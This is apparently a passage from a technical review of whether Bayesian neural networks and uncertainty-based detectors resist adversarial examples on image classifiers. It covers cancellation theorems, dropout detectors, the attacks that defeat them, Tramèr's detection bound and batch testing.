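The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior by matching its curvature at the peak. Here the posterior is unusually flat near the peak, so the Gaussian was far too wide and the model's predictions were uncertain on every input. This poor approximation caused the loss of coverage that Gal and Smith warned about.

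A bootstrap ensemble trains each of its members on a random resample of the data. Bekasov and Murray trained 1,000 members and found that the average was almost as easy to fool as a single model. Points that fooled one bootstrap ensemble also fooled a second, which gave the wrong class a probability of 0.957. Points found against one set of posterior samples gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.205 on a fresh set, so the attack had partly exploited the particular samples drawn. However, the setting favours Bayesian methods, because the model is linear in its features, the labels contain no noise and the data are scarce. With a large training set, the point predictor became immune as well.

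### Near-exact posteriors and holes in dropout uncertainty

Gal and Smith also ran experiments on a synthetic version of MNIST, which they built so that they would know how probable each image was. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, to describe each digit by two numbers. They kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian at each training image's position in this two-dimensional space, and decoded 5,000 points drawn from the resulting density.

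As an attack on an ordinary network progressed, the altered images became less probable. A BNN trained with HMC also had higher epistemic uncertainty where the density was lower. These findings support the idea that adversarial images lie away from the data and that a good posterior can be more uncertain there.

They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, a multi-step gradient attack that won a 2017 competition, and compared the results with those from random noise of the same size. The figures are the shares of images whose label changed.

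| Radius | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

At radius 0.2, the attack succeeded on 32% of images against the HMC network and 97% against the ordinary one. However, random noise alone changed 23% of the HMC network's predicted labels and only 3% of the ordinary network's.

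The attack was also weaker than it could have been because it drew one new posterior sample for every gradient, so each step used the gradient of a different network. An attacker with full access could average gradients over many samples before each step, as Feng and colleagues later did when they broke HMC networks on ordinary MNIST. Gal and Smith's result therefore doesn't show whether the model was robust or the attack was weakened by noise.

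On ordinary MNIST, Gal and Smith compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout. The two uncertainty estimates were correlated, but dropout had "holes", regions far from the data where its epistemic uncertainty fell to zero and HMC's did not. They exploited these holes in an attack that needs no gradients. They laid a grid over the two-dimensional latent space, queried the model's uncertainty at each grid point, and decoded the confident points furthest from any training image. In a small test, 76% of the resulting images received a class probability above 0.9 although they did not resemble digits, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack.

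Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes in the uncertainty estimates. With four networks, the success rate of the momentum attack at radius 0.175 fell from 91% to 79%. On photographs of cats and dogs, using five networks instead of one raised the area under the curve for detecting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both improvements were on a weak baseline, and Gal and Smith concluded that BNNs needed better inference methods.

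### Gradients that cancel

Carbone and colleagues instead started from the geometry of the data. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, since random pixels almost never form a digit. The *data manifold* is the surface on which real inputs lie, and it may have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

Their argument assumes an extremely wide network trained on unlimited data. Such a network fits the true labels everywhere on the data manifold, so its loss there is zero and an attacker who moves along the manifold finds no errors. Any direction in which the network is vulnerable must therefore have a component orthogonal to the manifold.

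The data do not determine what the network does in these directions. Suppose a network fits the data perfectly and has an orthogonal gradient $\mathbf{v}$ at some input. Carbone and colleagues show that another network fits equally well and has the gradient $-\mathbf{v}$ there. This second network is the first plus a small function that is zero on the manifold but slopes the opposite way just off it, and a wide enough network can represent the sum. If the prior is uninformative, both networks have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

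The last step had a gap, because showing that each network has an opposite partner does not show that the posterior puts equal total weight on gradients near $\mathbf{v}$ and near $-\mathbf{v}$. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extended version from the same group, describes the earlier cancellation as a conjecture and proves it for Gaussian processes, which BNNs approach as their width grows.

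The proof assumes that the manifold is a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin, that contains every training input $x_i$. After training on noisy values $\mathbf{y}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel $k$ is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha} = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Let $\mathbf{v}$ now be a unit vector orthogonal to the subspace. If the kernel depends on the dot product, $k(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, the slope of the mean in the direction $\mathbf{v}$ is

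$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because $\mathbf{v} \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. For a kernel that depends on Euclidean distance, the last factor is $\mathbf{v} \cdot (x - x_i)$, which is also zero when $x$ lies in the subspace. The kernels of wide, fully connected BNNs depend on $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x'$ and $x' \cdot x'$, and the same calculation applies. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to classification, where it concerns the latent score that the model converts into a probability.

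Reflecting all inputs across the subspace leaves these kernels unchanged, and the training points do not move because they lie in the subspace. The posterior is therefore the same on both sides, and a smooth function with this symmetry has zero slope perpendicular to the subspace.

### A worked example with one kernel

The squared-exponential kernel with unit variance is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

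where the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity between two inputs declines with distance. Let an attacker move from $x$ in the subspace to $x + h\mathbf{v}$, a distance $h$ away from it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to every training point increases by exactly $h^2$, so every kernel value shrinks by the same factor. The mean and the latent variance $s^2$ become

$$m(x + h\mathbf{v}) = e^{-h^2/2\ell^2}\, m(x), \qquad s^2(x + h\mathbf{v}) = 1 - e^{-h^2/\ell^2}\big(1 - s^2(x)\big).$$

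At a distance of one lengthscale, the mean is multiplied by $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, and a latent variance of 0.05 rises to $1 - 0.37 \times 0.95 \approx 0.65$. The table shows a classifier with a starting mean of 2, where a positive score means class A. The classifier uses the standard normal cumulative distribution to turn scores into probabilities.

| Distance off the subspace | Mean score | Latent variance | Probability of A from the mean alone | Probability of A after averaging |
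|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| $0.5\,\ell$ | 1.76 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| $1\,\ell$ | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| $2\,\ell$ | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The score gets closer to zero but never changes sign, so no step perpendicular to the subspace can change the label. Averaging over the latent variance lowers the confidence further, from 0.89 to 0.83 at one lengthscale, but does not change the predicted class.

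For this kernel, the protection is stronger than the general theorem guarantees. If the attacker moves within the subspace to $u$ and then leaves it, the score still has the same sign as $m(u)$. So if the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the attacker does best to use the whole length within the subspace.

### How much the cancellation protects

The theorem does not rule out attacks that move along the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues studied this on a small regression problem with two inputs, where all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, using either HMC or ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and averaged the size of the gradients over 70 points on the line. The HMC figures are for a noise standard deviation of 0.4.

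| Training | Hidden neurons | Gradient orthogonal to the line | Gradient along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 16 | 0.056 | 1.20 |
| HMC | 64 | 0.061 | 1.20 |
| HMC | 512 | 0.013 | 1.20 |
| SGD | 16 | 0.434 | 1.55 |
| SGD | 64 | 0.261 | 1.54 |
| SGD | 512 | 0.123 | 1.53 |

With 512 neurons, the HMC network's orthogonal gradient is about a ninth of the SGD network's. The gradient along the line is about 1.2 at every width, because the true function varies along the line and an accurate model must vary with it. An attacker who wants to shift a regression forecast can use this gradient. In classification, moving along the manifold should be harmless if the model is right everywhere on it, but real classifiers make errors there. *Adversarial Spheres* attributes the adversarial examples on its dataset to a small rate of such errors.

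The widest SGD network also has a much smaller orthogonal gradient than the narrowest one, so part of the benefit comes from width rather than the posterior. In this problem, exact inference would make the averaged orthogonal gradient zero at any width if the prior treats the two inputs alike. Swapping the two inputs' weights would then change neither the prior nor the fit to data with $x_1 = x_2$, so the posterior would be symmetric about that line. The small gradients left in the HMC networks probably come from the limited number of posterior samples.

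On the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, Carbone and colleagues also found that gradients shrank as they increased the network's width and the amount of training data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the averaged gradient approached zero as they included more posterior samples, and was already close to zero with 100. This second result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because if the gradients of 100 networks point in unrelated directions, their average is about ten times shorter than a typical one, whether or not the networks come from a posterior.

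A zero gradient also does not guarantee robustness. The function $1 - 10h^2$ has zero slope at $h = 0$ but turns negative once $h$ exceeds about 0.32. The general theorem concerns only the slope at points on the manifold, and a multi-step attack leaves the manifold after its first step. FGSM can succeed even when the gradient is very small, because it ignores the gradient's size. Both papers make this last point and test experimentally whether real networks resist attack. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they attribute the high robustness in those image experiments to errors in the attacks.

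The 2020 version has a further complication because it uses the gradient of the loss. For squared error, the loss $(f(x) - y)^2$ has gradient $2(f(x) - y)\nabla f(x)$. If a network fits a point exactly, this gradient is zero there, even if the output $f$ changes steeply nearby. A single vulnerable network can therefore have a zero loss gradient without any averaging. The 2022 proof avoids this problem by using the gradient of the output.

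The assumption of a linear subspace is restrictive for images. The orthogonal directions are those in which no training image varies, such as the corner pixels of MNIST, which are always black. The smallest subspace that contains tens of thousands of varied photographs is probably all of pixel space, in which case the exact theorem covers no direction. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the theorem holds approximately on curved manifolds, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat close up. The concentric spheres show one limit, since a correct classifier must change its answer somewhere between radius 1 and radius 1.3, in a direction orthogonal to both spheres.

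### A point predictor with the same gradient

The cancellation involves only the posterior mean, and a point predictor can have exactly the same mean. Kernel ridge regression picks the single function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|_k^2,$$

where the second term penalises functions that are irregular as measured by the kernel $k$. The solution is $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$ with $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$. With $\lambda = \sigma^2$, this is the Gaussian process mean. Kernel ridge regression therefore has the same zero gradient off the subspace and the same factor of 0.61 in the worked example, although it has no posterior and reports no uncertainty.

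A linear model with two inputs shows why some point predictors lack this property. The model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$, so the data contain no information about $w_2$. Gradient descent without a penalty on large weights never changes $w_2$. If its random starting value was 0.8, the trained model has a slope of 0.8 in the $x_2$ direction, which leads away from the data. With a penalty, the best value is $w_2 = 0$, so this slope is zero. In the Bayesian treatment, the posterior for $w_2$ is the same as its prior. If the prior is centred on zero, the average slope is zero, but individual posterior samples have positive or negative slopes.

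*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. Training on data from a linear subspace leaves a large gradient orthogonal to it, and the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. The advantage of BNNs is therefore over networks whose unused weights keep their random starting values. A penalty on those weights would remove much of the difference.

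Posterior spread in these weights can even do harm. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that a 20-layer network sampled with HMC did 25% worse than a MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by pixelation. The paper explains that the unconstrained weights have no effect on the training data, but a corrupted image varies in directions that the training images did not, and each posterior sample then responds according to its own arbitrary weights. A MAP solution with a prior centred on zero sets such weights to zero, so it is unaffected by the change. The paper proposes a prior with low variance in those directions, which makes the BNN behave more like the MAP solution. Although pixelation is not an attack, it takes images off the data manifold, where the cancellation theorem was supposed to help.

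### Robustness of random networks

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) studies networks with random Gaussian weights, which also become Gaussian processes at infinite width. It proves that, with high probability, changing the class of an input with $n$ components takes a change of at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the size of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that changes of this order are enough to fool any classifier with a fixed error rate, so the bound has the best possible dependence on $n$.

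The guaranteed distance is very small at practical input sizes. For an image with 784 pixels, all equal to 1, and a network without pooling, De Palma and colleagues' formula guarantees with 90% probability that the class stays the same as long as the changes to all pixels add up to less than about 0.027. They note that the constant in the formula is not sharp, and in their experiments the distances grew with $n$ as predicted.

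They extend the guarantee to Bayesian inference by assuming that the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Suppose one draws a true network from the prior, labels the training inputs with it, and then samples a network from the resulting posterior. Averaged over all possible labels, the sampled network has the same distribution as the true one. Inputs are therefore typically as far from the decision boundary of a posterior sample as from that of a random network. This argument applies to a single sample, so it does not show that averaging gives robustness. There is also no reason to think that a random network generated the labels of real photographs.

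De Palma and colleagues also trained ordinary networks by gradient descent to separate odd from even digits on MNIST and to sort the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The distance to the boundary was about the same as in random networks for MNIST images, but smaller by roughly a factor of three for CIFAR-10. They suggest several possible reasons, including overfitting and the greater variety of the photographs. They also suggest that gradient descent produces less robust networks than Bayesian inference, but the MNIST networks were also trained by gradient descent and showed no such loss of robustness on real digits.

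## Rejecting suspicious inputs by their uncertainty

Under Gal and Smith's theorem, a model can still be wrong when it is unsure, so the guarantee protects a system only if it declines to answer in those cases. Several groups have built systems that do this, mostly using dropout to approximate the posterior. They caught most attacks designed without considering the uncertainty score, but far fewer of those designed to account for it.

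### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A system that can decline needs a score $g(x)$, which is high when the prediction is doubtful, and a threshold $\tau$. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes the combination of a classifier $f$ and its score as

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) \le \tau \\ \bot & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means that the system rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. This is selective prediction.

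Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Lowering the uncertainty threshold for rejection usually raises accuracy on the answered inputs but reduces coverage. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images. If the 100 images with the highest uncertainty scores include 40 of those errors, rejecting them reduces coverage to 90% and raises accuracy on the rest from 95% to 98.9%. Rejecting 100 images at random would remove about five errors and leave accuracy at about 95%.

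The best rejection threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, answering with the most likely class has an expected loss of $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is that class's probability. The system should therefore answer when $p_{\max} \ge 1 - c$, a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1957. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

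Chow's rule assumes that $p_{\max}$ is the true probability. A network's softmax confidence is only an estimate, which the training data barely constrain on unfamiliar inputs. A posterior adds a check, because its samples should disagree on such inputs.

Epistemic uncertainty is not the best rejection score for every purpose. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as rejection scores on COVERTYPE, a standard forest-cover dataset, and total uncertainty worked best. A system meant only to avoid errors should reject a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, because it is likely to misclassify it, but a system meant to detect attacks should not, because nobody has tampered with the image.

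An attacker may want the system to accept an altered input with the wrong label, or to reject legitimate inputs. Robust accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to either attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a training method for robust rejection, warns that robust accuracy can improve while the ranking of inputs by uncertainty gets worse.

### Why attacked inputs were expected to look uncertain

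In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that an adversarial change must push an image off the data manifold, where the model has seen no data. Moving an image along the manifold can turn it into a real example of another class, but an adversarial change leaves the true class as it was.

They built two scores on this idea. One estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. This should catch an attacked image that lies far from the class it imitates, but may miss one that lies close to it. For those cases they added dropout uncertainty. They ran each image through the network $T = 50$ times with dropout on and measured how much the vector of class probabilities $p_t$ varied. Up to a constant factor, the score is

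$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p_t\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big\|^2,$$

the sum over classes of the variance of each predicted probability.

The table shows how often an attack raised this score above the original image's score. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The last attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that works.

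| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Basic iterative, continued well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The prediction held in most rows. But when the iterative attack continued after the label had changed, the CIFAR-10 network became more certain about the attacked image than about the original in about 96% of cases. Dropout passes disagree about an image at the decision boundary, but an attacker can choose to continue past it until the passes agree on the wrong class.

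The density score did catch these overconfidently classified images, so Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression. The combined detector reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. They trained it on examples of the same attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection.

### How Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector

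Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including both of these scores. With 30 dropout passes and a threshold of 0.02, the dropout score alone caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. When they used their own, stronger attack on the network without trying to evade the detector, the dropout score caught 75% of the attack images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

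They then attacked the network and the detector together. Their first attempt treated "detected" as an eleventh class whose score exceeds all the others whenever $U(x) > \tau$, and searched for an image that the combined model assigned to the target digit. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, which would have looked like a fairly good defence if the testing had stopped there. However, the optimisation had worked poorly because $U$ depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the objective used the class scores from before the softmax. No single weighting of the two worked throughout the search.

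The attack that succeeded did not use $U$ at all. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ fixed dropout masks, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks with raw class scores $Z_j$, and looked for a small change that made all of them choose the target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Each term in the sum decreases as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, until it exceeds that score by $\kappa$. If enough networks predict the target class, a network with a new random mask will probably predict it too.

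An attack that makes all the dropout passes agree on a confident wrong answer leaves little variance to detect. If every pass gives the wrong class a probability of at least 0.95, any two of the probability vectors have a squared distance of at most 0.005, and the variance score is at most half of that, 0.0025. The detector's threshold was 0.02. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

The detector forced the attacker to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average $\ell_2$ norm of the change grew from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If the attacker had been limited to changes of a fixed size between the old and new averages, many of these attacks would have failed. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely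 broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction. The attacker had little need to know the defender's exact weights, since images made for one dropout network also fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time.

Their results also count against the manifold argument. On CIFAR-10, 80% of their attacked images had a higher density score than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with a version of the same attack that alters few pixels. Whether an attacked image looks unnatural in the last hidden layer therefore seems to depend on the attack.

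### The case for mutual information

Feinman and colleagues took their variance score from Gaussian processes, which use predictive variance to measure uncertainty. Smith and Gal argued for mutual information, the epistemic part of total uncertainty. Predictive entropy is high for any ambiguous image, so a detector based on it will wrongly flag ambiguous natural images.

They illustrated this by blending pairs of MNIST digits of different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 7 gives two faint, overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training data. Averaging their positions in the latent space of an autoencoder and decoding the result gives a plausible digit that could be either. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, whereas mutual information had a clear peak only for the pixel averages.

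They also explained why variance had worked. Mutual information can be written as

$$I = \sum_c \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_{tc} \log p_{tc} - \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c\Big),$$

where $p_{tc}$ is the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$ and $\bar{p}_c$ is its average. Replacing $\log p$ with its first-order approximation $p - 1$ turns this into the sum of the variances, $U(x)$. For two samples of 0.7 and 0.3, the variance score is 0.080 and the mutual information is 0.082 nats. For 0.99 and 0.01 the approximation is rougher, with 0.48 against 0.64.

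Smith and Gal compared a 50-layer network's scores on photographs of cats and dogs with dropout on and off, using the same weights. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random image that is clean or merely noisy. These results are for the smaller of their two radii.

| Attack | AUC, entropy, dropout off | AUC, entropy, dropout on | AUC, mutual information | Labels changed, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on |
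|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 76% | 90% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 74% | 92% |

Mutual information was the only score better than chance, although its AUC of 0.73 is too low for a practical detector. An entropy AUC of 0.07 means that the model was more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one in 93% of pairs. Rejecting images with suspiciously high confidence would have detected this attack well, but an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the attack earlier.

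Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, but their table shows that on cat and dog images the attacks changed more labels with dropout on. This may be partly because dropout also lowered the network's accuracy. The attacks tried only to change the label. Feng and colleagues later re-ran the experiment with corrections.

### Fooling a Gaussian process on both counts

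Dropout is a crude approximation, so its failure doesn't show whether a more accurate posterior would also fail. Gaussian processes partly test this, because their uncertainty is smoother and, for small datasets, closer to exact. Early results were promising. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) reported that even untuned thresholds rejected attacked inputs in many settings.

A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty part of the attack. For an input $x$, they looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies two conditions:

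$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{confidence}(x + \delta) > 0.95 \;\text{ and }\; \text{uncertainty}(x + \delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).$$

The confidence is in the wrong class. The second condition defeats any threshold on the uncertainty that would have accepted the original input.

The attack was tested on spam detection and on pairs of classes from MNIST and FashionMNIST, with classifiers fitted to only 750 examples. It succeeded on every input, though the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change to the input. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change was 0.029 when the attack targeted only confidence and 0.030 when it also had to keep the uncertainty low. The changes were not small on every task, and were largest for trousers and ankle boots.

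Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to a BNN. They had not attacked it directly because its uncertainty changes too abruptly from one input to the next for their optimiser. The BNN misclassified many of the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, but it was generally uncertain when it misclassified inputs made to fool an ordinary network. The attacker therefore needed access only to another Bayesian model of the same task, not to the BNN itself. The tasks had two classes and little data, so the experiment does not show how well such attacks transfer between large models.

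### A landmine classifier whose uncertainty rose

Researchers in applied fields still test uncertainty scores against attacks that ignore them. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a 50-layer network to tell landmines from grenades, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. They ran it 100 times per image with dropout on and used the variance as the score. For one image, which the attacks made the network misclassify, they report these values:

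| Version of the image | Variance |
|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | 0.222 |
| FGSM, radius 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM, radius 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM, radius 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD, radius 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD, radius 0.03 | 5.614 |

The FGSM and PGD attacks were designed to raise the classification loss and did not constrain the variance. An attacker who knew about the score could attack many dropout passes at once, as Carlini and Wagner did, or add the variance to the loss. The increase therefore shows how the score responds to attackers who do not know about it.

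Even against these attacks, no variance threshold works for all the reported images. A different image, which was noisy but classified correctly, had a variance of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch any of the FGSM versions would also reject it.

The PGD variances of 2.454 and 5.614 probably come from the raw scores, because the variances of four class probabilities cannot add up to more than 0.75. Dropout acts just before this network's last layer, so doubling that layer's inputs would quadruple the variance of its scores even if every pass predicted the same class. PGD may therefore have raised the variance by making the scores larger, without making the passes predict different classes. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that other attacks may not raise the variance in the same way.

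### What a robust detector would imply

These failures have a common explanation that applies however a detector computes its score. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though perhaps a very slow one.

Call a system with a reject option robust on an input $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The system may not reject $x$ itself, which rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

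1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

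$$\|x' - x\| \le \|x' - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at radius $\epsilon$, so any input it accepts within that distance has the correct label. The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every input that an attacker has moved by up to $\epsilon/2$.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let $x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and suppose the detector accepts a wrongly labelled point at 1.05. If the attacker moves the input to 0.5, the classifier searches from 0 to 1 and finds only correct labels. If the attacker moves it to 0.6, the classifier searches from 0.1 to 1.1 and may find the wrongly labelled point. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

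Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever the predicted class changes within $\epsilon/2$ of it. It rejects ordinary images more often, because it accepts only those on which the classifier is stable.

The theorem applies to any detector, including a threshold on epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Smith's idealised BNN, which is confident and correct on all natural images and unsure about every adversarial one, would be a robust detector. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a robust classifier at half the radius, so building such a BNN should be about as hard as solving robust classification.

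Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors. The error rates reported by Feinman and colleagues imply at least 43% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.7. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 43% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.35, where the best known classifier reached 36%. Other claims implied much larger gaps. For example, a detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% where the best classifier reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any that existed, and none of their papers mentioned this implication. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

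The main objection is that step 2 requires a search over a high-dimensional ball, which is intractable for a neural network. A good detector could therefore exist without yielding a usable classifier. Tramèr accepts this but argues that a breakthrough in detection would still be surprising, because nobody knows how to use extra computation at prediction time to improve robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, which suggests that a lack of data limits robustness. The construction needs no more data than the detector did.

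Certified results fit the theorem closely. One certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. Classifiers have improved since 2021, so some detection claims that looked implausible then would now imply less of a breakthrough.

### Testing a batch of inputs

The theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by testing whether a batch of recent inputs differs from a reference set of clean ones. The method has no posterior, and uses two statistics to measure "uncertainty" as variation in the last hidden-layer features of an ordinary point predictor.

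The *variance discrepancy* compares how widely the features spread in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel $k$, which equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the spread of a set $Z$ of $n$ feature vectors is

$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i, z_j),$$

and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the statistic is 0.09. Because of the square, a batch that is unusually tightly clustered also raises it.

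To compute the *perturbation-based covariance discrepancy*, USAD adds small random noise to each image several times and uses a covariance matrix to summarise how the image's features move. It then compares the matrices from the batch with those from the reference set. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for the correlation between them on clean data.

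A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the reference set and the batch, then repeatedly shuffles and splits the pool, recomputing the statistic each time. If the batch is clean, the statistic from the real split should be similar to those from the shuffles. With 99 shuffles and a 5% limit on false alarms, the test raises an alarm only if at most four shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, since $(1 + 4)/100 = 0.05$. The limit holds for any kind of clean data, provided the reference set comes from the same distribution.

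Zhou and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knows it. They changed PGD to raise the classification loss and lower the detection statistic at the same time. The table gives the share of fully attacked CIFAR-10 batches that each test detected at a radius of 4/255.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | Ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
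| Variance discrepancy | Aware of the test | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Covariance discrepancy | Ordinary PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Covariance discrepancy | Aware of the test | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| USAD (both) | Ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD (both) | Aware of the test | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The variance discrepancy detected ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but when attackers took it into account, it detected only 19% of batches of ten images and 61% of batches of 50. The covariance discrepancy's detection rate fell much less, perhaps because it is hard to make an image both cross a decision boundary and become stable under noise.

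The combined test did much better than either statistic alone, perhaps partly because the attack on it was weaker. The combined statistic is harder to optimise, and Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed for a similar reason. So 0.818 is an upper limit on how well USAD detects batches of ten from an informed attacker.

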